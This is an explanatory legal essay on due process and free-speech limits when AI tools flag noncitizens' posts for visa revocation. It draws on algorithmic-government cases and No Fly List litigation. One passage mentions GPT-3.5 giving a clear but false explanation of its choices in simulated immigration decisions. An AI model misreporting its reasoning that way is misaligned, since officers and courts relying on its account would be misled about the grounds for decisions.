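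If an officer wanted to revoke a student's visa over a flagged post and have the student detained, a court would first ask whether the Constitution protects what the student stands to lose. People in the United States have a protected interest in their liberty, so the Constitution limits detention and removal. It is less clear whether it protects the visa itself. An applicant abroad fails at this step because due process for someone seeking entry is whatever procedure Congress provides.

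The student's interest is considerable, since detention and removal can mean losing a degree, job and home. The risk of error depends on the flag and the review that follows. In the earlier screening example, about 1,200 innocent people were still flagged alongside 97 true cases, even after a careful review. Showing these people the post, the translation and the proposed reason could expose many of the mistakes.

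The extra work would be modest. If each reply took an hour to read and check, about 1,300 replies would take one employee roughly eight months. Early notice could also help a dangerous person flee or destroy evidence. Officials could reduce that risk by saving the posts first, and in an urgent case they could detain someone and explain why immediately afterward. A case about an opinion article does not seem as urgent.

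On these assumptions, the balance favors notice and a chance to respond before revocation. A court could still find a prompt hearing afterward sufficient, as the Supreme Court did in Eldridge's case. More procedure would also do little for someone like Öztürk. The reviewer had understood her article correctly, so she needed a limit on officials' grounds for revoking a visa.

### What belongs in the record

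People can also challenge an error under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, without having to prove a constitutional violation. The Act lets courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or contrary to law, and students used it to win back their SEVIS records. It does not override consular nonreviewability, and judges disagree about whether section 1201(i) also blocks challenges to mass visa revocations.

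A court can normally review only a final action, meaning one that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. A screening flag would probably not qualify, because an officer still has to act on it. The Third Circuit held in 2019 that the termination of a student's SEVIS record can be a final action. Immigration judges can't review such terminations, so a student who had to wait for removal proceedings would never get a ruling on the termination.

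The agency must also explain its decision. Under the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision of 1983, it has to consider the relevant evidence and connect the facts to its choice. The *Chenery* decision of 1943 limits the government to the reasons the agency gave at the time. Stating that software had rated a post as high-risk would be a weak explanation, because it wouldn't show how the post met the legal standard.

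Courts also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law in 2024, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes. A judge with jurisdiction could therefore decide independently whether supporting a boycott counts as supporting terrorism.

Courts judge the decision on the record, which is the material the agency had before it. If an officer relied on a model's output, the output belongs in the record, as an analyst's report would. The prompt belongs there too, because small changes to it can alter the result, as they did in the tests on antisemitic incidents. Without an error rate, a judge can't tell how much weight the officer should have given the output. If the agency never measured one, a court could ask whether relying on the tool was reasonable.

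Agencies have some grounds to object to disclosure. They usually keep internal deliberations out of the record, and might argue that prompts are part of those deliberations. Vendors may claim trade secrets, and disclosure could help people evade the screening. Judges can address much of this concern by reading material privately or restricting who sees it. A more basic problem is that the agency compiles the record and courts normally presume it is complete. People who don't know that officials used software are unlikely to notice that its output is missing.

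Caputo proposes extending the record with a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An update that effectively changed the rule being applied would require a new procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, which would give agencies a reason to measure their errors. But a tool can pass an audit and still misread one person's dialect, so people would also need to see what the tool produced about them and have a chance to rebut it.

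### Algorithms in schools, Medicaid and unemployment offices

Courts have dealt with opaque software in other parts of government. Houston's school district used a private company's statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and tried to remove teachers with low ratings. The company treated its code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. The district also told teachers that correcting one person's data would require rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's results.

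In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their separate argument that using the model was irrational. The teachers hadn't proved how often the model was wrong, but the district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently verify.

Idaho's Medicaid program used a formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When it cut some people's budgets, it at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. After years of litigation over inadequate notices, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Its developers had discarded about two-thirds of their original records because of errors and missing data.

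From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that treated many discrepancies between workers' and employers' records as fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that some people no longer checked, and could find them guilty if they didn't answer within ten days. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong.

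That is a precision of 7%. The state also reviewed about 31,000 findings that staff had some part in, and 44% were wrong. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. A federal appeals court let due process claims against officials proceed in 2019, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state.

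Michigan could measure its errors because it had the files and a reasonably clear definition of fraud. The people who sued in all three states had an advantage over visa applicants, because courts recognize that the government can't take away a public job or an existing benefit without due process. The cases are better precedents for people already in the United States, if limits on jurisdiction don't keep their claims out of court.

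### Using AI to explain decisions and appeal them

AI might also make decisions easier to challenge. Caputo argues that courts came to rely on records and written reasons because judges couldn't master every technical subject, but that this paperwork has become hard to follow. A general-purpose model could explain technical material in plain language, identify the assumptions behind a decision, and let judges or the public ask questions about a large record cheaply.

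A student facing removal could get a plain explanation of the charge, a second translation of a disputed post, or a search for evidence that the officer missed. An agency could run the same search before refusing anyone. The USCIS appeals office has often criticized officers for ignoring evidence in the file.

Caputo acknowledges that such systems would need testing for each use, monitoring and legal safeguards. Caputo considers the more ambitious idea that AI could verify whether a decision was right to be speculative and dependent on technical advances. Caputo also treats understanding a decision as necessary for accountability but not a substitute for it.

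An explanation can also be clear but false, like GPT-3.5's answer about gender in the simulated immigration choices. Checking a model's written reasons for a refusal would require the original output and the officer's notes, so the agency's disclosure duties matter here too.

Cheaper analysis would most help people who already receive evidence and have someone to appeal to, as green card applicants in the country often do. A visa applicant who receives only a statute number has almost nothing for a model to analyze. Khalil had lawyers and the evidence from a nine-day trial, but the Board still would not examine the basis for the Secretary's letter.

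## Lawsuits over the No Fly List and the terrorist watchlist

Travelers were suing over the No Fly List long before officials began checking students' posts in bulk. Like those checks, the list involves secret judgments about who might be dangerous. It is part of the terrorist watchlist and bars people from commercial flights to, from, within or over the United States. A foreign student brought the first No Fly case to reach trial.

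### A form completed backwards

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect, was studying for a doctorate at Stanford University when Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, nominated her to the watchlist in November 2004. The fullest account of her case is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019). Kelley filled out a form that listed six databases, with instructions to check the ones in which the person should *not* appear. He instead checked the ones he wanted her in, the visa lookout system, the Selectee list and two files shared with Canada and Australia. He put her on the No Fly List and in a border inspection database by leaving those boxes blank. The court record does not explain why he wanted her on any list.

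On January 2, 2005, Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco's airport on her way to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. The government took her off the list around that time. She flew to Hawaii the next day, gave her paper and went on to Malaysia.

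Meanwhile, her name was in a stack of pending revocations at the State Department's visa office. An official there wrote on January 3 that the files contained "virtually no derogatory information". The office did not have time to call each agent to find out why the FBI was investigating each person, so it decided to treat the opening of an investigation as enough to suggest that a person might be ineligible on terrorism grounds.

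The department revoked Ibrahim's visa on January 31 because of an investigation that the visa office had not looked into. Another official told the embassy in Kuala Lumpur that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa. Ibrahim found out in March, when she tried to fly back to California and airline staff would not let her board. By then the revocation had led to a new entry in the visa lookout system, which warned officers that she might be inadmissible on terrorism grounds. The investigation would also count against her when she applied for another visa.

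### Eight years to find the mistake

Ibrahim asked the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to review her case that month. Almost a year later, the agency replied that it had corrected any records that needed correcting. It did not say whether her records had needed correcting or whether she was on a list. She had sued in January 2006, before the reply came.

Her status kept changing without her knowledge. Two weeks after she sued, an official asked for her removal from every list because the FBI had closed its case and found no link to terrorism. The Terrorist Screening Center removed her from the watchlist that September, put her back in March 2007 and removed her again in May. In October 2009 the government listed her again, under a secret exception to the usual standard of reasonable suspicion. This entry went only to the visa and border databases. Two months later a consular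 officer refused her a visa to attend proceedings in her lawsuit and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

The government first argued that the trial court could not hear Ibrahim's claims, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit twice. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that a foreigner who had left the United States could still bring constitutional claims if she had a "substantial voluntary connection" to the country. It found that Ibrahim's years at Stanford and her continuing work with American colleagues met that test.

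The government then tried to withhold evidence by invoking the state secrets privilege, which covers evidence that would harm national security if released, and two weaker privileges for security and police information. Judge William Alsup read the disputed documents, mostly in private. He let the government withhold nearly all the classified ones but ordered it to release most of the others.

Ibrahim's lawyers learned her watchlist history in May 2013, more than seven years after she sued. Kelley discovered his mistake only when they questioned him under oath that September.

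The government had promised not to rely on evidence it withheld. As the trial approached, it asked Alsup to dismiss the case because so much of the evidence was secret. He refused, and tried the case over five days in December 2013, closing the courtroom at least ten times. Ibrahim could not attend. Her daughter, an American citizen who was due to testify, missed her flight because of another watchlist error. The daughter's record was in a category that does not apply to citizens, used for judging whether foreigners are admissible to the United States. Officials corrected the error the next day.

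### What Ibrahim won, and what it cost

At trial the government conceded that Ibrahim was not, and never had been, a threat to national security. Alsup ruled in January 2014 that the government had violated her right to due process. Under the *Mathews* test, he weighed her interests in being free to travel, free from detention and free from the humiliation of a public arrest. He did not have to estimate the risk of error because the government had admitted one. He found TSA's reply inadequate because it gave her no assurance that anyone had found the mistake and corrected every copy of it.

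Alsup ordered officials to search all their watchlist databases, delete or correct anything that came from Kelley's form, and swear that they had done so. Correcting the central watchlist would not necessarily fix other agencies' copies. He compared the problem to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He also ordered the government to tell Ibrahim that she was off the No Fly List, which terrorism provision it had used to refuse her visas, and that she could apply for a waiver.

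But he did not order the government to give her a visa. He had read the secret information behind the 2009 and 2013 refusals and said it justified them "if accurate". That information did not come from Kelley's form, and Ibrahim and her lawyers had no way to test whether it was accurate. Inadmissibility on terrorism grounds also does not always mean that the applicant is dangerous, since one of the grounds covers the spouses and children of inadmissible people.

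Alsup also rejected the idea of warning everyone whom an agency nominates to the watchlist, because the warnings would help real terrorists. In his view, a person's right to respond begins only after the government takes a concrete action that a court can review.

Ibrahim's lawyers worked without pay. A federal law lets people who defeat the government in court recover their legal costs, unless the government's position was "substantially justified". The lawyers asked for about $3.9 million in fees and expenses, and Alsup awarded about $455,000, or 12%. In 2019, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit told him to recalculate, because he had judged the government's position stage by stage instead of as a whole. In December 2020, when Ibrahim still could not enter the United States, the two sides settled for an undisclosed amount, according to *Lawyers who challenged “no-fly” order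 finally get paid* (2020), an article on Papers, Please!, a site that campaigns against travel controls.

The government had taken Ibrahim off the No Fly List within about a day of her arrest, but she had to sue to find out what had happened and to get a court to order a search for the copies.

### The redress program before and after *Latif*

Since 2007, travelers have been able to complain to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which replaced the form that Ibrahim used. The program sends possible watchlist matches to the screening center, where staff check the existing records and may ask the agency that nominated the person for more information, but do not conduct a new investigation.

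At first, everyone received much the same letter as Ibrahim. In 2010, ten people whom airlines had refused to board sued in Oregon. Lawfare, a national security law site, explained that the government would not tell them whether they were on the No Fly List, why, or on what evidence.

Judge Anna Brown of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon ruled for the plaintiffs in *Opinion and Order* (2014), in the case then called *Latif v. Holder*. She found that the Constitution protected their interests in international air travel and their reputations. The plaintiffs had lost jobs and medical treatment, and some could not reach their spouses or children. People who did not know the allegations could not correct them, and Brown held that the procedure for challenging a listing violated both due process and the Administrative Procedure Act. Other courts also found the old procedure unconstitutional,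 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*.

The government revised the program in 2015 and told several plaintiffs that they were not on the list. The table compares the two procedures for a person on the No Fly List, as described in *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019), a later ruling in the same lawsuit.

| | Before 2015 | Since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
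| Is the person on the list? | The letter neither confirms nor denies it | The first letter confirms it |
| Which criterion applies? | Not disclosed | A second letter, on request, names it |
| Reasons | Not disclosed | The second letter may summarize the unclassified reasons, in full or in part |
| Evidence | Not disclosed | None of the original evidence in the four cases that reached the appeals court |
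| Chance to respond | A complaint, without knowing the allegations | A written reply to the second letter |
| Final decision | Screening center | Head of TSA, with reasons as far as security allows |

The amount of detail in the second letter varies widely. One man's letter listed his alleged statements to FBI agents, while another man learned only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen.

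Only citizens and permanent residents whom the No Fly List has kept off a plane are entitled to these fuller letters. That excludes foreign students with visas, like Ibrahim, and citizens who get extra questioning at every border crossing because of an entry elsewhere on the watchlist.

The figures on outcomes are old. According to a Justice Department audit that Alsup cited, the screening center closed 388 redress inquiries between January 2005 and February 2007. In 13% of them, the person complaining was not the one on the list. In another 20%, or about 78 cases, the center had to remove the person's identity from the watchlist. These results predate TRIP, so they can't show whether the revised letters help more people clear their names.

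Under the revision, the head of TSA makes the final decision, so a challenge to the listing itself must now go directly to a federal court of appeals, which reviews the agency's record. Ibrahim's lawyers found Kelley's mistake by questioning him, which lawyers normally cannot do in a court of appeals. People now get more information from the agency but are less likely to find out what is missing from their files.

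### Why the revised procedure survived

Four American citizens from the Oregon case remained on the list after the new review. The government alleged that two of the men had trained with militants in Somalia, and that one of them had also fought there. It alleged that a third had distributed a terrorist preacher's lectures, called online for the bombing of Jewish settlements and said he was willing to fight American forces in Iraq. The fourth was the man who had traveled to Yemen. No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and the men deny that they are a threat.

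The men who sued over the No Fly List argued that its criteria were too vague, partly because they rest on predictions. Two experts testified in writing that they knew of no method that reliably predicts terrorism. Judge Fisher, writing for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, replied that courts already accept predictions of future crime when they detain juveniles before trial or sentence murderers. The men pointed out that those defendants get lawyers and hearings, but Fisher thought this was an argument about procedure, not vagueness.

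Fisher called it "a valid concern" that the criteria don't specify which associations, trips or online activities might put someone on the list. But he held that anyone who had done what the government alleged would have known it would raise suspicion. He did not decide whether the criteria are too vague for other people.

The men also wanted the government to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. They noted that reasonable suspicion lets the government list people it thinks are probably harmless. Fisher accepted the lower standard because Congress had told TSA to stop people who "may be" a threat. Reasonable suspicion has no official numerical threshold. If it meant a 20% chance, and agencies judged the chances perfectly, four out of five people who only just met the standard would be harmless.

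Fisher's rule on disclosure was more generous to people on the list than the outcome of the case. They are generally entitled to all the reasons for their listing and to the original evidence, including evidence in their favor. The government may withhold only classified material that truly affects national security, and where it can, it must compensate by, for example, providing a summary or showing the material to a lawyer with a security clearance. Judges must examine the government's claims critically.

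The government had given the four men no original evidence, not even the unclassified part. Fisher read the secret filings and concluded that any mistake was harmless, because seeing more would not have helped the men undermine their listings. He also found that they were not entitled to a live hearing, though others might be. On the ACLU's page *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al*, the men's lawyers object that without a hearing the men could not establish their credibility or cross-examine witnesses.

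### Delays that the Constitution does not cover

A person who can still fly has a weaker case. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 23 American citizens said that being on the wider watchlist had caused them repeated trouble. The court ruled for them because the watchlist burdened their travel through searches and delays, and because it harmed their reputations in a way that met the "stigma-plus" test (SC Lawyers Weekly, 2021). That test requires a person to show reputational damage plus the loss of some legal right or status.

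The Fourth Circuit reversed the decision in March 2021. It held that the government has long had latitude to regulate travel and guard the borders, according to a summary of *Elhady v. Kable* (2021) on Justia, a legal information site. The plaintiffs described delays of a few minutes to twelve hours, and none said he had been unable to cross a border. Lambe, a legal journalist, quoted Judge Wilkinson as calling such delays "not atypical for travelers". The court also rejected the reputation claim.

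Without a protected interest, the plaintiffs had no right to any particular procedure, so even proof that the watchlist had a very high error rate would not have changed the result. Halliday and Hanna (2021) noted in *Case Summary* that the Sixth and Tenth Circuits had already upheld the watchlist.

### When the government removes the name

The government can also try to end a lawsuit by taking the person off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen and Sudanese émigré, claimed that officials had put him on the No Fly List without due process and because of his race, national origin and religion. The government removed him in 2016 and argued that the court had nothing left to decide, according to Justia's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024).

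The Supreme Court disagreed. In *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*, Howe (2024) explained that Justice Gorsuch wrote that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct has a "formidable burden" to show that it will not happen again. Otherwise the defendant could get the case dismissed and then resume the conduct. The government had promised not to put Fikre back on the list based on "currently available information", which covered what he had already done, but not what would happen if he did similar things in the future.

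The ruling let Fikre's lawsuit continue without deciding whether his listing had been lawful. Most courts rejected a similar argument from the government after it restored students' SEVIS records in 2025.

More recent litigation has not made these lawsuits easier to win. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Khalid, a man on the No Fly List. The court said that national security "outweighs [his] individual travel preferences", since he could travel by other means (quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). Damage to his reputation did not help his case either, because he had not argued that he also lost a legal right or status. Fisher had taken the burden on travel more seriously, noting that flying is often the only practical way to travel long distances, but both courts ruled for the government.

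### What carries over to AI flags

Some of the secrecy in these cases would be harder to defend in speech screening, because a public post is not classified and its author has already seen it. Under Fisher's rule, a student with a protected interest, such as someone in detention, would have a strong claim to see the post and the government's translation. Officials could more plausibly withhold how they found the post, or other intelligence in the file.

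If the government did withhold the post itself, a judge reading the file alone would be a poor substitute for the post's author. Alsup and Fisher could judge whether a document was properly secret, but they were less able to judge whether it was true because they heard only one side. A judge in that position might never learn that a threatening sentence was a quotation or a joke.

Courts have also accepted predictions about terrorism without asking for an error rate, and those rulings would help an agency defend a risk score. But the four men in *Kashem* lost their vagueness claim because of specific things they had allegedly done. A student flagged for a "hostile attitude" could more easily argue that they had no warning of what was prohibited. Fisher noted that the Supreme Court applies its strictest vagueness test in deportation cases. Watchlist policy forbids nominations based *solely*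 on speech that the First Amendment protects, while USCIS officers may count some political opinions against a green card applicant.

Ibrahim's trouble with copied records could recur with AI flags. Analysts may put a flag in a report, the State Department may revoke a visa because of the report, and the revocation may create a warning for the next consular officer. Correcting the software's output would not change the later records. An agency could trace those records only if it had logged where each flag went.

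The lawsuits were also slow. The Oregon plaintiffs waited about five years for a better procedure, and Ibrahim waited eight for a judgment. Most students would have finished or abandoned their degrees by then.

### Where the comparison fails

Fikre, the four men in *Kashem* and the plaintiffs in *Elhady* were all American citizens, who have a right to enter the country that visa applicants lack. If courts won't protect citizens from twelve-hour delays at the border, they are unlikely to protect a foreigner whose visa application takes months longer because of a flag.

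Ibrahim's case is closer, but it is a fragile precedent. She won a correction of her No Fly records, but not a visa. Alsup's order to name the exact provision behind the refusals relied on a Ninth Circuit ruling that the Supreme Court threw out the following year in *Kerry v. Din*. People still in the United States are in a stronger position because they don't have to show a "substantial voluntary connection" before claiming constitutional rights.

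A watchlist entry also requires an official to nominate someone, normally by citing specific facts, whereas software can flag a person no official has considered. That difference matters, but Ibrahim's case shows that human nomination can be a weak safeguard. Kelley misread a form, and the visa office then acted on his investigation without asking what it was about.

One wrong setting in a screening program could affect thousands of people at once. Such a mistake might be easier to notice than a single form with the wrong boxes checked, as the mass termination of student records was, but it could be harder to explain in court. Ibrahim's lawyers could question an agent and show him the form. If the error had come from software, they would have needed the settings, the output and someone who understood both.

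## Court rulings on visa revocation for speech

Plaintiffs in recent cases about foreign students and researchers want courts to rule that the government can't act against people for lawful opinions, even after a perfect hearing, whereas most travelers who sued over the No Fly List wanted a fairer way to contest their listing. Four district courts ruled for such plaintiffs between September 2025 and October 2026, though one decided only that the case could go ahead. A federal appeals court ruled that Mahmoud Khalil had brought his claims in the wrong court.

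| Who sued | Court and date | What the court decided | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | Massachusetts, September 2025 | The policy of deporting pro-Palestinian protesters is unlawful | Speech |
| Mahmoud Khalil | Third Circuit, January 2026 | A district judge could not hear his claims | Jurisdiction |
| Platform researchers | Washington, D.C., July 2026 | A visa policy on "censorship" work is probably unlawful | Speech |
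| A student newspaper | Northern California, August 2026 | Two provisions are unconstitutional when used against protected speech | Speech and vagueness |
| Labor unions | New York, October 2026 | A suit over social media surveillance can proceed | Right to sue |

None of these decisions turned on how accurate an AI system is.

### The professors' case

On September 30, 2025, Young found in the AAUP case that officials had a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and faculty who joined pro-Palestinian protests. He ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment because it discriminated by viewpoint, meaning that it targeted one side of a debate for its opinions. He also ruled that it violated the Administrative Procedure Act, both because it was unconstitutional and because it was arbitrary.

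The policy was unwritten. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026), the later ruling in the student newspaper's case, quotes Young's finding that officials had gone beyond the executive orders' instruction to target antisemitic harassment and violence. They had relied on a definition of antisemitism that includes some lawful opinions, such as a comparison between Israeli and Nazi policy.

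An unwritten policy is also hard to stop because, unlike a published rule, it has no text that a court can visibly set aside. On January 22, 2026, Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, but a student who lost a visa a month later would still have had to prove that the same policy was behind it. Young added what he called a "sanction", which would have let members of the two plaintiff associations quickly challenge any harmful change to their immigration status. The First Circuit put the sanction on hold. By late November 2026, both sides had filed their briefs in the appeal, but the court had not set a date for argument.

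### The student newspaper's case

The Stanford Daily and an anonymous student on an F-1 visa challenged the two statutes that officials had relied on. One is the part of the foreign-policy ground that covers lawful beliefs, statements and associations, and the other is the power to revoke a visa at any time. The government could still use both if it dropped the policy in Young's case.

On August 28, 2026, Judge Noel Wise held that both provisions violate the First and Fifth Amendments "as applied to enforcement based on protected speech". The government can therefore still revoke a student's visa over a drunk driving arrest, for example.

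Wise heard no witnesses because the two sides agreed to a trial on a written record of about 2,200 pages, largely from the Massachusetts trial. Wise asked why they wanted a judge who had not seen the witnesses to work from the transcripts when Young had already made findings of fact. The two sides then agreed to accept Young's findings. The two rulings therefore share much of their factual basis, and a successful challenge to those findings in the First Circuit could also weaken the California decision. The government would have trouble challenging the findings in California because its lawyers told Wise they did not dispute them.

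The judgment is a declaration and does not order the government to stop, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (2026). Xu and Upadhyay reported in *Stanford Daily wins free speech lawsuit against Trump administration* that Wise considered an injunction "not appropriate at this stage", and they expected the government to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. A declaration settles the legal position between these parties, and the plaintiffs can return to court for an order if officials ignore it. It doesn't bind judges elsewhere, so a student in Texas could cite the decision, but a judge there might not follow it.

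### No warning of what is forbidden

The Fifth Amendment claim was about vagueness. A vague law doesn't give people notice of what it covers when they are deciding what to say. The letters and hearings that people on the No Fly List fought for concern a later kind of notice, which is notice of a decision after someone has come under suspicion.

Courts object to vague laws because ordinary people can't tell what the laws forbid and because officials can enforce them however they like. According to Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Newspaper Says Trump Visa Stance Violates Speech Rights*, the newspaper made both arguments in its complaint, saying that noncitizens get "no guidance" on when their speech might compromise foreign policy interests and that the provisions give Rubio "unbounded, unbridled, and unconstrained discretion".

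The test for the foreign-policy ground is harm to a compelling foreign-policy interest, but this depends on what the Secretary thinks American interests are, which can change after the person has spoken. The revocation power has no test. Öztürk published her article in March 2024, a year before officials used it to justify revoking her visa. She could not have learned from the revocation statute when she published it that she might lose the right to study at her university for criticizing it.

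A hearing would not solve this problem, because a student accused of harming foreign policy has no fixed definition to argue against, as someone accused of a defined offense would. Even John Armstrong, who approved revocations, testified that some statements about Israel "could" count, or that whether they did would depend on the whole case.

The government could argue that the vagueness rule doesn't apply to the revocation power because that power doesn't forbid anything. In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to advisory sentencing guidelines because they only guide a judge's discretion. But a visa holder who can lose the right to stay over an article has much the same reason to keep quiet as someone facing a written ban. The government could also argue, as Fisher did about the No Fly List, that people who plainly should have expected trouble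 can't complain that the rule is unclear for others. That argument would be stronger against someone who urged a bombing than against someone who wrote an opinion article.

Two federal judges in New Jersey had already questioned whether the foreign-policy ground was constitutional. In 1996 Judge Maryanne Trump Barry held it unconstitutionally vague in the case of Mario Ruiz Massieu, a former Mexican official. The Third Circuit reversed her decision because Ruiz Massieu had not first gone through the immigration courts. In June 2025 Judge Michael Farbiarz, who was hearing Khalil's case, called it "very likely an unconstitutional statute", as The Intercept (2025) reported. He reasoned that an ordinary person would not expect to be deported for harming foreign policy when the Secretary had not found any effect on relations with another country. The Third Circuit reversed him too, on jurisdictional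 grounds, so neither reversal settled whether the law is vague.

Software makes the gap in the law more obvious because somebody has to tell a classifier what to look for. If the statute has no definition, whoever writes the instructions will supply one. In practice, that person decides what students may safely say, but students never see the instructions. Publishing them would give students some warning but would not make punishing protected speech lawful.

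### Researchers who study online platforms

The same First Amendment objection succeeded, at least provisionally, in a dispute unrelated to Israel. In May 2025 the State Department announced a policy restricting visas over work that the administration regards as censorship, such as social media moderation. In December the government extended the policy to permanent residents, who could face deportation over work on disinformation. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study how platforms affect society, sued over the policy.

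Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy on July 14, 2026, while the case continues. According to the Knight Institute, he found that the policy probably discriminates by viewpoint because it applies only to people whose work is "pro-moderation". He wrote that the government "presses its enforcement thumb against one side of the scale". Researchers risked exclusion if they wanted platforms to remove more material, but not if they wanted less removed.

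The government argued that foreign officials had been pressuring platforms to suppress Americans' speech. Boasberg accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in keeping out officials who do this. But the policy also covered academics and fact-checkers, who have no power to censor anyone. Some had stopped or narrowed their research, and others no longer wanted to speak publicly about it. He found that this harmed the coalition itself, so the coalition had the right to sue.

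The policy also covers visa applicants, while the professors' and students' cases concern people already in the country. Boasberg's decision could therefore apply more broadly, but it is less settled because he has so far decided only what the coalition can probably prove.

### The government's case

Trump administration officials have said the student cases are about who may be a "guest" in the United States, not about free speech. The legal form of this argument is that Congress and the president decide which foreigners may come and stay, and that the government can require a foreigner to leave without accusing them of a crime.

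Some older Supreme Court decisions support this view. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Court let the government deport three longtime residents because they had once belonged to the Communist Party. In 1999, in a case about supporters of a Palestinian group, the Court held that people in the country unlawfully generally can't fight deportation by showing that the government singled them out for their associations. It left open a possible exception for "outrageous" discrimination.

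But neither decision fits the recent cases exactly. In 1952 the government could also imprison citizens for advocating its violent overthrow, so *Harisiades* did not clearly give noncitizens less protection than citizens. The students in the recent cases were in the country lawfully until officials acted against them. If the 1999 rule applied to someone whose visa the government had just revoked, the government could use the revocation itself to defeat a challenge to it. Supporters of the students can also cite *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court said that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech.

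Courts have more reason to defer on foreign policy in some cases than in others. Judges are poorly placed to decide whether letting in a foreign minister will damage an alliance. They need less expertise to see that a campus newspaper article is an opinion, and the difficulty of judging diplomatic effects is no reason for officials to act against only one side of a debate.

The closest contrary ruling on social media screening is *Doc Society v. Pompeo*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Two documentary film organizations challenged the rule that visa applicants must list their social media accounts. In 2023 the judge dismissed their First Amendment and Administrative Procedure Act claims because they ran "headlong" into the political branches' discretion over immigration. In June 2025 the appeals court held instead that the organizations lacked standing (the right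 to bring the case) because they had not shown that winning would repair the harm they alleged, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025). The appeals court therefore did not endorse the argument about discretion.

The rule in that case was also neutral, at least on paper, because it required every applicant to disclose accounts, regardless of what they had posted. A court could uphold such a rule and still forbid officials to refuse applicants for opinions found in those accounts.

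### Khalil's appeal

The government has done better when it argues about which court should hear a case. The Third Circuit's *Opinion of the Court* (2026), issued on January 15, concerned three orders in which Farbiarz had stopped the government from deporting Khalil, ordered Khalil's release and intervened in his immigration case. The appeals judges agreed that New Jersey was the right place for Khalil's habeas petition, although agents had first detained him in New York. But two of the three held that immigration law barred Farbiarz from hearing Khalil's claims before the removal case was over.

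That ruling was only about procedure and, as the ACLU of New Jersey pointed out, did not address the central First Amendment arguments. It is therefore wrong to cite it as approval for deporting someone over a protest, though it can have a similar practical effect on a person who stays in detention until a court is allowed to hear those arguments.

Other district judges had released students before deciding whether their arrests were lawful. A Vermont judge ordered Öztürk's release in May 2025 partly to reduce the chilling effect that her "arguably unconstitutional detention" might have on other noncitizens, according to The Intercept. The government appealed that order and the orders that freed Mohsen Mahdawi and Badar Khan Suri.

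In May 2026 the full Third Circuit refused to rehear Khalil's case. Five judges wanted a rehearing, short of a majority. In a dissent quoted by ABC News (2026), three of them warned that the ruling would "leave the Executive Branch to check itself". Four days later the Third Circuit put its decision on hold to give Khalil time to go to the Supreme Court, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Khalil v. Trump*.

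On October 19, 2026, Mahmoud Khalil asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. Raymond and Allen (2026) noted in *Palestinian activist Mahmoud Khalil asks US Supreme Court to hear case* that the Third Circuit's ruling had made it possible for the government to arrest him again. He has also been under a final removal order since April, which allows him to bring his constitutional claims to a court of appeals, though that route is slower.

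The Supreme Court may want to settle the matter because similar questions had reached at least three other appeals courts by mid-July 2026, including the Eighth Circuit in *Hoque v. Trump*. If Khalil wins, judges could hear such claims sooner, but they would still have to decide whether the First Amendment protects him. If he loses, the suits by professors, newspapers or unions might still continue, because these plaintiffs have no removal case to wait for.

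### The unions' suit and the accuracy of AI

The unions' case deals most directly with automated screening. The three unions allege that the State Department and Homeland Security use AI to help search the online speech of millions of noncitizens for disfavored opinions, and threaten immigration consequences to silence them. They want the court to end the program and stop officials from using the posts already collected.

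In its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss the unions' case for lack of jurisdiction. The government filed a second motion after the unions amended their complaint. On October 1, 2026, Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the unions have "organizational and associational standing" and that he has jurisdiction, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, which quotes his order.

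Organizational standing lets the unions sue over harm to themselves, such as having to divert resources. Associational standing lets them sue on behalf of members who could have brought the case themselves. This helps in a surveillance case, because a member who is afraid to post under their own name may also be afraid to sue.

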